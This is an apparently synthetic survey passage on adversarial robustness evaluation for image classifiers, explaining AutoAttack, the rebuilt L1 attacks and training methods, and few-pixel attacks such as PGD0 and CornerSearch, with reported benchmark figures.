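# Attack ensembles for sparse, patch and multi-norm adversarial perturbations

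## What do standard attack ensembles test, and what falls outside them?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, where much of the research has taken place, the alteration is usually small enough that a person would still give the image its original label. Researchers have proposed many defences, but better attacks later broke most of them. It has therefore become common to test a defence with an attack ensemble, a set of ready-made attacks that run on the same images with settings that aren't tuned to the model. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It was built for changes that are small in the L∞ or L2 norm, two ways of measuring the size of a change. An attacker can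 also repaint a handful of pixels or paste a small patch over one corner of the image, and those changes are not small in either norm.

A classifier computes a score for each class and assigns an image to the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns the image x to class c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a different class, the distance between x and z is at most some radius ε, and z is a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The distance and validity conditions determine which changes the attacker can make. These allowed changes and the attacker's knowledge of the model make up the threat model. AutoAttack's usual setting is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model completely.

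### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that for norm balls (all changes up to a given size in some norm) the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by running attacks and counting the images that the classifier still gets right.

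An adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a better attack might still succeed on the images that survive. The surviving share is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the gap may be large.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given image alters the model's decision. The share of images with such a proof, called the certified bound, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since an image without a proof may still be safe. One model on the public RobustBench leaderboard has both a certified bound and an attack result. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64% and its certified bound is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a 0.4-point range. Bounds this close come with lower accuracy on unaltered images, of which this model classifies only 44.73%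 correctly, against 93.68% for the leaderboard's top entry. For models not trained for certification, the certified bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, which is why Croce and colleagues rank models by attacks alone.

### How AutoAttack works

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD computes how the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier is) responds to each colour value, takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back to the nearest point of the permitted set, and repeats. The user must choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look strong. AutoAttack's versions use Auto-PGD, or APGD, which sets the step size automatically, starting at 2ε. At intervals, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and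 restarts from the best point so far.

One APGD run maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The other uses what Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw class scores. For a wrong class t that the attack aims at, the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t the score of the target, and z_π1, z_π3 and z_π4 are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The attack aims in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

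FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the model's decision instead of starting from a fixed radius. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, and it also tries nine targets. The fourth member, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, which uses the model's outputs but no gradients. It runs a random search, proposing changes and keeping those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

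The ensemble uses two losses because cross-entropy can fail numerically, and a defence can cause this unintentionally. If the score of the correct class is far above the rest, the model's probability for that class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the model's decisions. The DLR loss avoids the problem because the constant cancels. Croce and Hein report results for a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient had been zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made even plain PGD far more effective.

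This is an instance of gradient masking: the gradients of a defence mislead the attack, so that the model appears more robust than it is. A better loss repairs the case above, but it cannot repair gradients that point the wrong way for other reasons, and here the black-box member earns its place. The k-Winners-Take-All defence replaces a network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the k largest values in a layer. Its inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The four attacks, each run alone on a model with 79.28% accuracy on unaltered images, disagreed wildly:

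| Attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four together | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best by a wide margin, and the gradient attacks lowered accuracy by about two more percentage points by breaking images it had missed. Using Square Attack is consistent with a white-box threat model, since an attacker with full knowledge of the model doesn't have to use all of it. The robust accuracy estimate of 18.50% was still much too high. The RobustBench leaderboard now lists 7.40% for the same model, mostly because Square Attack was restarted 30 times.

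The four attacks run one after another, and each receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In the documentation of the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show the log of a run with 50 images and only the two APGD attacks. The model classifies 46 images correctly before the attacks. The cross-entropy run breaks 19 of these, and the DLR run tries the remaining 27 and breaks one more. That leaves 26 of 50, a robust accuracy of 52%. Skipping broken images does not affect the score, because a single success by any attack counts an image as broken, but it makes the amount of computation depend on the model. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted forward and backward passes through the network. AutoAttack's L∞ version needed 192 passes for one defence, which it broke on every image, and 6,691 for another, which withstood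 it on two thirds of the images.

AutoAttack performs well on the threat models it was designed for. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 published defences without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one, where the result was 0.03 points higher. In 13 cases, the drop exceeded ten points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not claim that it is exhaustive.

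### What the standard benchmark ranks

*RobustBench* turned AutoAttack into a league table. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, so its choice of threat models has a large say in what "robust" means in practice. By Croce and colleagues' own list, the adversarial rankings are these:

- CIFAR-10, with L∞ radius 8/255 and, in a separate ranking, L2 radius 0.5
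- CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, with L∞ radius 8/255
- ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with L∞ radius 4/255

The benchmark also ranks models on common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack is reliable on them. For admitted models, a separate column gives the best known robust accuracy whenever another attack has outperformed AutoAttack. For example, a model that adds an operation called MeanSparse to an existing robust network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered the figure to 73.10%.

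None of these rankings covers sparse changes, which are concentrated in a small part of the image. A smaller leaderboard, MultiRobustBench, ranks CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including L1 attacks, so Scionis and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that available benchmarks leave out sparse perturbations. Neither these rankings nor MultiRobustBench includes patch attacks or changes to a few pixels.

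### The other threat models on one image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of 3,072 amounts to add to those numbers, and the threat models differ in which perturbations they allow.

The L∞ ball limits the largest change to any single value. At radius 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to about 3% of its range. The L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the list of changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), here to 0.5. The L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an L1 radius of 12 and defines the threat model as the part of this ball that keeps all values between 0 and 1. Without that restriction, an attacker could change a single colour value by 12, far outside the range of a valid image.

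The L0 threat model allows at most k entries of the input to change, but doesn't limit how much each one changes. Some authors count pixels, while others count single colour values, called features. The two counts are not comparable, since 24 RGB pixels contain 72 features.

An adversarial patch is a small connected region of an image whose content, and often position, the attacker may choose freely. A 5 × 5 square fits on a CIFAR-10 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. Such a patch changes at most 25 pixels, so an attacker with an L0 budget of 25 pixels can apply any of these patches and can also change pixels scattered across the image.

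In a union threat model, the attacker can pick a perturbation from any one of several norm balls, and can pick a different ball for each image. The attacker can't combine budgets, for example by using up the L∞ budget and then adding an L1 perturbation on top. A model is robust on an image only if it withstands every perturbation in all of the balls, so its robust accuracy for the union can't exceed its lowest robust accuracy for a single ball.

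These sets can be compared by the largest sum of absolute changes (L1) and the largest Euclidean length (L2) that each allows in an image of 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a sum of 8/255 × 3,072 = 96 and a length of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows the greatest sum when the attacker spreads the change evenly, and that sum is 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7. An L1 budget of 12 allows the greatest length when the attacker changes 12 values across the full range from 0 to 1, and that length is √12 = 3.46. Fully changing 24 pixels, which hold 72 values, gives a sum of 72 and a length of √72 = 8.49.

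| Permitted change | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 length | Values that may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | 3,072 |
| L2 radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 3,072 |
| L1 radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | 3,072 |
| 24 pixels | 1 | 8.49 | 72 | 72 |
| One 5 × 5 patch | 1 | 8.66 | 75 | 75 |

At these radii, none of the three balls contains another. The L∞ ball includes perturbations with L2 lengths far above 0.5 and L1 lengths far above 12. The L2 ball includes perturbations with L1 lengths above 12, and it permits a change of 0.5 to a single value, sixteen times the L∞ limit. The L1 ball includes perturbations that exceed the other two limits with a dozen large changes. Faint changes to a few pixels fall within every ball, but no ball contains the whole few-pixel set. This is true for any image. Full-range changes require colour values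 that start at 0 or 1, but even a mid-grey value can move by 0.5, so changing 24 pixels of an entirely grey image can produce an L1 length of 36 and an L2 length of 4.24.

A model that withstands every change in one set also withstands every change in any set it contains, but none of these sets contains another. Robustness to one therefore guarantees little about the others. For example, the largest L1 ball that fits inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5 also has radius 0.5, so robustness throughout that L2 ball guarantees L1 robustness only up to one twenty-fourth of the usual L1 budget.

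### Two senses of transfer

Asking whether AutoAttack "transfers" to these other threat models can mean two things. One is whether the attack method still works, that is, whether an adapted version finds most of the adversarial examples that exist in the new setting. PGD needs a rule for taking steps that increase the loss and a rule for returning to the permitted set. Both rules are simple formulas for L∞ and L2, but they have to be reworked for any other set. Croce and Hein did this for an L1 version of AutoAttack, and Zhong and colleagues later built Sparse-AutoAttack for changes to a few pixels.

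For geometric reasons, a good L∞ or L2 score doesn't guarantee that a model is robust to L1 changes, a few repainted pixels or a patch, though a trained network might still happen to generalise. Scionis and colleagues ran the L∞, L2 and L1 versions of AutoAttack, each at its standard radius, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a model that Gowal and colleagues had trained only for L∞ robustness. The model's robust accuracy was 66.5% under L∞, 64.2% under L2 and 9.1% under L1.

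The 9.1% L1 score is an upper bound. A stronger attack could only lower it, so a weak attack can't explain why it is so low. A high score would have been much harder to interpret, because it could have come from either a robust model or an attack that became less effective when it was adapted to the L1 ball.

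## Why did attacks on the L1 ball have to be rebuilt?

Each round of PGD takes a step meant to raise the loss, then returns the image to the permitted set. Both parts are easy for L∞. The step moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The attack then clips each value to within 8/255 of the original, and again to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping twice gives the exact projection because the L∞ ball and the pixel range are both boxes. The L1 ball isn't a box, and until 2021 the PGD attacks that researchers ran on it handled both parts badly enough that several models looked more robust than they were.

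### A step that moves one value

PGD's usual step is the steepest one, meaning the step that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, among all steps of the same length in the threat model's norm. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same length to the step whichever colour value it is applied to, so the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient. An attack of 100 such steps therefore changes at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values.

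Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, needed an L1 attack fast enough for training, so they replaced the one-value step with a denser one. Their attack, Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE), changes a fixed share of the input values, those with the largest gradients, by equal amounts. It skips any value at 0 or 1 whose gradient points out of the range. With a share of 1%, a common setting on CIFAR-10, each step changes about 31 values. On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the one-value version. It also beat an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Tramèr and Boneh suspect relies too heavily on its first few steps. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained for L∞ robustness, at an L1 radius of about 7.8, SLIDE reduced accuracy to 19.4%, while EAD, an optimisation attack that takes more computation, reduced it to 17.6%.

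The best share varies by model, though. Croce and Hein later ran SLIDE with five shares against twelve CIFAR-10 models at radius 12. A share of 1% worked best on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. Choosing the wrong share can lead an evaluator to greatly overestimate a model's robustness without realizing it. An L∞-trained model by Engstrom and colleagues kept 14.2% accuracy against SLIDE with a share of 1%, but 59.4% with a share of 10%.

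### Clipping hides part of the permitted set

SLIDE and a similar PGD attack by Maini and colleagues projected the perturbed image onto the L1 ball and then clipped it to the pixel range. The result always satisfies both constraints, but Croce and Hein showed in *Mind the Box* that it often isn't the nearest image that does, and that this weakens the attack.

Projection onto the L1 ball alone subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets changes smaller than λ to zero, with λ chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to the radius ε. For example, if an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), and a step with ε = 0.5 lands on u = (1.5, 1.0), the changes are 0.6 and 0.5, which total 1.1. Subtracting λ = 0.3 from each leaves 0.3 and 0.2, so the projected point is (1.2, 0.7). Clipping turns this into (1.0, 0.7). The total change is now 0.3 instead of 0.5, because clipping removed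 the 0.2 by which the first value exceeded 1.

The exact projection takes account of how far each value can move before it reaches 0 or 1. Call this room γ_i. In the example it is 0.1 for the first value and 0.5 for the second. The size of each change after projection is

max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, γ_i)).

If these sizes add up to at most ε when λ is zero, the projection leaves λ at zero. Otherwise it picks the λ that makes them add up to exactly ε. Here the first value changes by 0.1, which leaves 0.4 of the 0.5 budget for the second. This corresponds to λ = 0.1 and gives the point (1.0, 0.9). Finding λ takes one sort of the values and one pass through the sorted list, so the exact projection takes about as much computation as the approximate one.

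Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection is always at least as far from the original image, in L1 distance, as the clipped point, and generally farther when a step overshoots the ball and the clip removes something. They describe the approximation as hiding part of the permitted set, as the two-value example shows. The exact projection returns (1.0, 0.9) for every landing point whose second value is at least 0.9 and whose first value is larger than the second by at least 0.1. The two-stage version returns it only if the first value is larger by exactly 0.1, which almost never happens in practice. The point (1.0, 0.9) is a corner of the permitted set. If the loss is close to linear, its maximum lies at a corner, so corners are the points an attack most needs to reach.

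In a simulation with random images, Croce and Hein found that the approximation was worst for sparse steps. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the clipped point ended up well inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, which is within this range. This was not a concern for the other norms because of their radii. An L1 budget of 12 can move a dozen values across their full range, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 pushes few values past 0 or 1.

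SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues improved only slightly when given the exact projection with no other change, so the projection can't have been the whole problem.

### The steepest step inside both ball and box

The one-value step also ignores the pixel range. Suppose the loss is linear with gradient w. The attacker wants the perturbation δ that maximises

w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … + w_dδ_d,

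subject to |δ_1| + … + |δ_d| ≤ ε and to every x_i + δ_i staying between 0 and 1.

Without the range condition, the attacker would put the whole budget into the value with the largest |w_i|. The range condition limits that value's change to 1 − x_i if its gradient is positive and x_i if it is negative. Every unit of change uses the same amount of budget, so the best strategy is greedy. The attacker takes the values in decreasing order of |w_i|, moves each one all the way to 0 or 1 while the budget allows, and uses whatever remains on the next value.

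If the gradient on the two-value image is (3, 2), the one-value step adds all 0.5 to the first value. Clipping then removes 0.4 of that, so the loss rises by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The greedy step adds 0.1 to the first value and 0.4 to the second, so the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. It ends at (1.0, 0.9), the corner that two-stage projection almost never reaches.

If colour values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can change by 0.5 on average, so it takes around 2ε values to use up a budget of ε. Croce and Hein calculated the exact expected number, which is 24.67 for ε = 12, and proved a lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, or 18.5 at this radius. SLIDE's denser step had been a practical fix for slow progress, and the calculation helps justify it, since 31 values is roughly the right number. But the best number depends on the image and the gradient, so no fixed share of values suits every case.

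### How L1-APGD searches

Changing 25 values per step would still be slow, because attacks usually run for only about 100 steps. L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein built on this analysis, therefore starts with dense steps and gradually makes them sparser. Like SLIDE, it moves the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts. It sets the number of values to move and the step size automatically.

The attack begins by moving a fifth of all values, 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the iterations, it counts how many values the best perturbation so far changes and divides that count by 1.5 to get the new number of values to move. Dividing keeps the steps sparser than the perturbation they are refining. Towards the end of a run, the average number settles near 2ε, although the rule doesn't use 2ε and the number varies between models.

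The step size starts at ε, the full radius. If the number of values to move is still at least 95% of what it was at the previous check, the perturbation has nearly stopped getting sparser, which suggests that the steps are too large for further progress. The attack then divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step size to ε and restarts the search from the best point. The reset is meant to let the search explore widely again, because sparser steps can reach parts of the permitted set that denser ones could not.

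L1-APGD also starts its search in a larger ball than the attack permits. The points with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of the permitted set, and finding them from within the set can take many iterations, but they lie in the interior of any larger ball. L1-APGD spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, always within the pixel range. Each time the radius changes, it projects its current result onto the smaller set and continues from there. For ε = 12 and 100 iterations, this means 30 steps at radius 36, 30 at radius 24 and 40 at radius 12, and only the last 40 produce images that count as attacks.

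Croce and Hein compared the methods on two CIFAR-10 models, one trained for L1 robustness and one for L2. Even without the larger balls, 25 steps of L1-APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than 100 steps of either older PGD attack, since both older attacks soon stopped improving. Using the larger balls lowered robust accuracy further. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the approach beyond L1 by deriving steps that account for the pixel range for every Lp norm with p of at least 1.

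### The rest of the ensemble

L1-AutoAttack has the same four members as the original. The cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses are unchanged, and L1-APGD runs five times with each, for 100 iterations per run. FAB already had an L1 version, so Croce and Hein included it as it was. Square Attack kept its budget of 5,000 queries but needed a new way to generate proposals.

The L1 version of Square Attack picks two random square windows in the image at each query, erases the current perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget in the other. It then multiplies the whole perturbation by three and applies the exact projection. The older L2 and L∞ versions instead clip the result to the pixel range, which worked poorly for L1, probably because of the same geometry that hampers SLIDE. Tripling makes the perturbation sparser. For example, changes of 0.4 and 0.1 already fit a budget of 0.5, so the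 projection would leave them as they are. If they are first tripled to 1.2 and 0.3, the projection subtracts up to 0.7 from each, which removes the smaller change and leaves 0.5 on the larger one (if the pixel range allows it). The attack keeps a proposal if it narrows the gap between the score of the correct class and the best wrong score.

This attack beat the two black-box alternatives that Croce and Hein tried on all twelve models, usually by a wide margin. It reduced the accuracy of an L∞-trained model by Carmon and colleagues to 34.5%, compared with 60.8% for the Pointwise Attack, which earlier L1 studies had relied on, and 64.1% for an L1 adaptation of ZO-ADMM. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial examples, but it couldn't shrink the perturbations below the radius within 5,000 queries.

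### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran L1-AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12. For five of the twelve models, they could compare their result with an L1 robust accuracy reported by the model's developers.

| Model | Reported | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% |
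| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2% | 15.1% |

The first three models were trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and they lose between 3 and 8 points, so their L1 robustness was real but overstated. The other two were trained only against L∞ attacks, and nearly all of their apparent L1 robustness disappears. The last row is for a retrained network, because Kim and colleagues could not share theirs for privacy reasons. Croce and Hein trained new ones with the published code and tested the variant that held up best against L1 attacks. That variant matched the original's L∞ robust accuracy but not its accuracy on unaltered images. The drop from 81.2% to 15.1% is too large for this mismatch to explain much of it, but the 15.1% was not measured on the original network.

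Limited to a single run of 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss, L1-APGD left the lowest accuracy of all the attacks on eleven of the twelve models. On six of those eleven, the next-best attack left accuracy more than four percentage points higher. L1-APGD was also fast, taking 27 seconds for 1,000 images on one small network, compared with 25 for SLIDE and 149 for B&B, an attack by Brendel and colleagues that was often the closest to it in effectiveness.

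The gaps narrow with larger budgets. The next table shows the robust accuracy of six of the models. The column for older attacks gives the combined result for EAD, SLIDE, B&B, the Pointwise Attack and ALMA (an augmented-Lagrangian attack) as one ensemble.

| Model | SLIDE | B&B | Both L1-APGD attacks | Five older attacks | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with L1-APGD | 65.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
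| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 51.7% | 47.7% | 46.5% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| Rice and colleagues (L2) | 28.1% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 22.5% | 59.3% | 27.2% | 20.2% | 16.9% |
| Xu and Yang | 13.9% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues (L∞) | 8.7% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The model by Xiao and colleagues uses the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which misled gradient attacks under L∞ as well. It classifies 79.4% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy was still 75.0% under ALMA and 78.6% under FAB, so either attack alone would have made the defence look almost fully robust. The two L1-APGD attacks lowered accuracy to 27.2%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.2%. Combining the L1-APGD attacks, FAB and Square Attack lowered it to 16.9%. On the other eleven models, adding FAB and Square Attack to the L1-APGD runs lowered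 the result by 0.3 points at most. Square Attack therefore usually adds very little for its 5,000 queries per surviving image, but on this model it turned a poor estimate into a tolerable one. Even 16.9% is probably too high, given how much restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the same defence's L∞ score.

Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar failure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and traced it to the network's first layer. Against a network trained for L∞ robustness, SLIDE left 66.9% accuracy at L1 radius 10, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left 15.0%. The first layer had learned threshold filters that stay off until a pixel's brightness passes about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L∞ attack limited to changes of 0.3 can't switch the filters on. An L1 attack may change a pixel by more than that, but the filters have zero gradient below the threshold, so the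 attack can't use the gradient to find which pixels to brighten, even with a better projection.

The ensemble also missed some adversarial examples that older attacks found. On four of the twelve models, the five older attacks together broke more images than L1-AutoAttack did, by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 points. The 0.6-point gap was on the model that Croce and Hein had trained with L1-APGD, the only model on which a single attack, B&B, beat the whole ensemble. They suspect that the model had slightly overfitted to the attack it saw in training. This is a reason to test a defence with at least one strong attack that wasn't used in its training, though the gap is small. The five older attacks used more than twice the ensemble's computation, and at a radius of 8 they didn't beat it on any model. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ensemble did better on two of four models, by up to 1.4 points, and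 worse by 0.2 points on the other two.

### Why training against L1 attacks kept failing

Adversarial training attacks the current model at every step and trains it on the resulting images. The attack therefore has to be fast, and the model stays vulnerable to any kind of perturbation the attack misses. For L1 this went wrong repeatedly. Tramèr and Boneh found that a model trained with a fixed SLIDE share overfitted and gained no general robustness. They avoided this by drawing the share at random between 0.5% and 20% for every attack and using 20 steps instead of 10. Croce and Hein report that a model Maini and colleagues trained on L1 PGD alone had less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12.

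Croce and Hein reproduced the failure by training a CIFAR-10 model with 10-step SLIDE at a share of 1%. At first, the model became robust against both SLIDE and L1-APGD. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, though it still appeared robust under SLIDE. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting and knew it from L∞ training with single-step attacks, but here it occurred with a ten-step attack. Raising the share to 5% prevented the collapse, but the model reached only about 50% robust accuracy. Training with 10-step L1-APGD produced the model in the first row of the table above, which beat the best earlier model by about eight points.

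They tentatively suggested that because SLIDE's perturbations all have roughly the same sparsity, the model may learn to resist that kind and train on little of the rest of the L1 ball. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took this explanation further in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They blame moving only the values with the largest gradients, which strongly biases an attack towards sparse perturbations. A model can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to denser ones.

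Their remedy, Fast-EG-ℓ1, takes one step along the whole gradient instead of selecting values, scales the step by the gradient's L2 length, and projects the result onto an L1 ball. This denser step cures the instability. The ball used in training has twice the radius of the one used in testing. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 12, this gave 50.27% robust accuracy, compared with 38.15% when training at the test radius and 48.10% at three times that radius. Among the other fast methods that Jiang and colleagues compared under AutoAttack, the best reached 48.35%, and the common single-step method FGSM-RS reached 36.29%. Training with L1-APGD reached 55.77%, but it took 2.58 hours, compared with 0.67 for Fast-EG-ℓ1.

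Adversarial training against few-pixel attacks can also collapse when it uses single-step attacks. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trace that collapse to attacks that change poorly chosen pixels.

### Dense perturbations inside the L1 ball

The bias towards sparse perturbations affects testing as well as training. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) credits Jiang and colleagues with showing that L1-AutoAttack finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE can't. This fits how the attacks work, since L1-APGD's early steps change hundreds of values and SLIDE's steps never change more than a few dozen.

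*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) gives an idea of how common dense perturbations are. The study kept the L1 budget fixed, capped how much any single value could change, and ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN on undefended classifiers. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. For L1-APGD on a CIFAR-10 network, the capped perturbations spread over the equivalent of about 90 values, compared with about 37 for uncapped perturbations with the same total change. However, the CIFAR budgets were 2 and 4, well below the usual 12, and undefended networks are easy to fool in any case. On a network trained for L∞ robustness, L1-APGD did need large changes to individual values, as one would expect of a model that has learned to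 resist small ones.

Shirian and colleagues also tested the effect of late clipping on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255. They either enforced the cap at every step by exact projection or ran the attack without the cap and clipped the finished perturbation. L1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images with projection and 47% with late clipping. For FMN, the rates were 92% and 4%. SLIDE's clipping is much milder because it happens at every step and the attack can partly recover, but it still discards budget that a projection would have used elsewhere.

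Their results also show that a single run of L1-APGD can miss many adversarial examples. On ImageNet, against an undefended vision transformer, it succeeded on 63.50% of images with no cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples on at least 15% of the images. On another ImageNet network, restarting the attack for a total of five runs instead of one cut the advantage of a looser cap from 4 points to 2. L1-AutoAttack combines ten runs of L1-APGD with two other attacks, and on a CIFAR-10 network it succeeded on 98.5% of images, compared with 96.2% for single-run L1-APGD. The study does not include a test of the full ensemble on the transformer, so how much of the 15-point gap it would close is unknown.

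Zhong and Liu treat the dense perturbations as a reason to look beyond L1. An L1 limit doesn't guarantee sparsity. The L1 ball had seemed a natural substitute for a sparsity limit because it is convex, which makes it manageable for gradient methods, and because attacks on it usually produced sparse perturbations. Someone worried about a few repainted pixels has to limit the number of changed pixels directly, which makes the set of allowed perturbations nonconvex.

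## Why can random search beat gradients when only a few pixels may change?

An attacker who may change 24 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image has to choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. Gradients help much less with choosing the pixels than with choosing the colours, which an attack can adjust little by little. There are about 2 × 10^48 ways to pick 24 pixels out of 1,024, and once an attack has changed 24 pixels, it can change a new one only by fully restoring one it has already changed.

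### Why projection settles on pixels too early

For any one choice of 24 pixels, their 72 colour values can range between 0 and 1, and all other values stay at their originals. The images permitted by each choice form a convex set, but the full L0 set is the union of these sets and is not convex. For example, if the budget is one pixel, the attacker may darken pixel A or pixel B, but the image halfway between those two results changes both pixels and breaks the limit. A gradient step usually changes nearly every value in the image, so it almost always leaves the permitted set, and the projection then determines which pixels keep their changes.

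Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, worked out this projection and built an L0 version of PGD on it, called PGD0. After each gradient step, PGD0 clips every pixel to the valid colour range and computes a gain for it:

gain_i = ‖y_i − x_i‖² − ‖y_i − z_i‖²,

where x_i is the pixel's original colour, y_i its colour after the step and z_i the clipped colour. The k pixels with the largest gains keep their clipped colours, and the rest go back to their originals. This projection is exact, so the approximation error that weakened the older L1 attacks plays no part here.

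The projection tends to keep pixels it has already picked, because their changes accumulate while changes to the other pixels are erased after each step. Suppose two grey pixels start at 0.5 and the budget is one pixel. If the first step adds 0.20 to the first pixel and 0.15 to the second, the projection keeps the first change and erases the second. If the gradient then favours the second pixel, the next step might add 0.10 to the first and 0.25 to the second. The first pixel is now 0.30 from its original value and the second only 0.25, so the projection keeps the first again, although changing the second would now raise the loss faster.

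Larger steps reduce this lock-in. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) ran PGD0 on CIFAR-10 with steps that move each colour value by 0.5 on average before projection. With steps this large, however, the choice of pixels depends mostly on the size of the current gradient. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, but a few-pixel attack usually needs changes that cover much of the colour range. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD0's weakness to the discrete structure of the L0 set, which makes continuous optimisation prone to getting stuck.

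Croce and Hein's other attack, CornerSearch, doesn't use gradients. It changes one pixel at a time to each of the eight corners of the RGB colour cube (the colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1) and records how far each change moves the classifier's scores towards a wrong class. On CIFAR-10 this takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries. It then combines several one-pixel changes at random, drawing them from the N best and favouring those ranked higher. The i-th change has probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so with N = 100 the best change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth. The attack tries many combinations of two pixels, then of three, and so on until one succeeds. Each combination is drawn independently, so a poor early choice doesn't restrict later ones. However, the ranking doesn't account for how pixels act together, and computing it takes many queries for large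 images.

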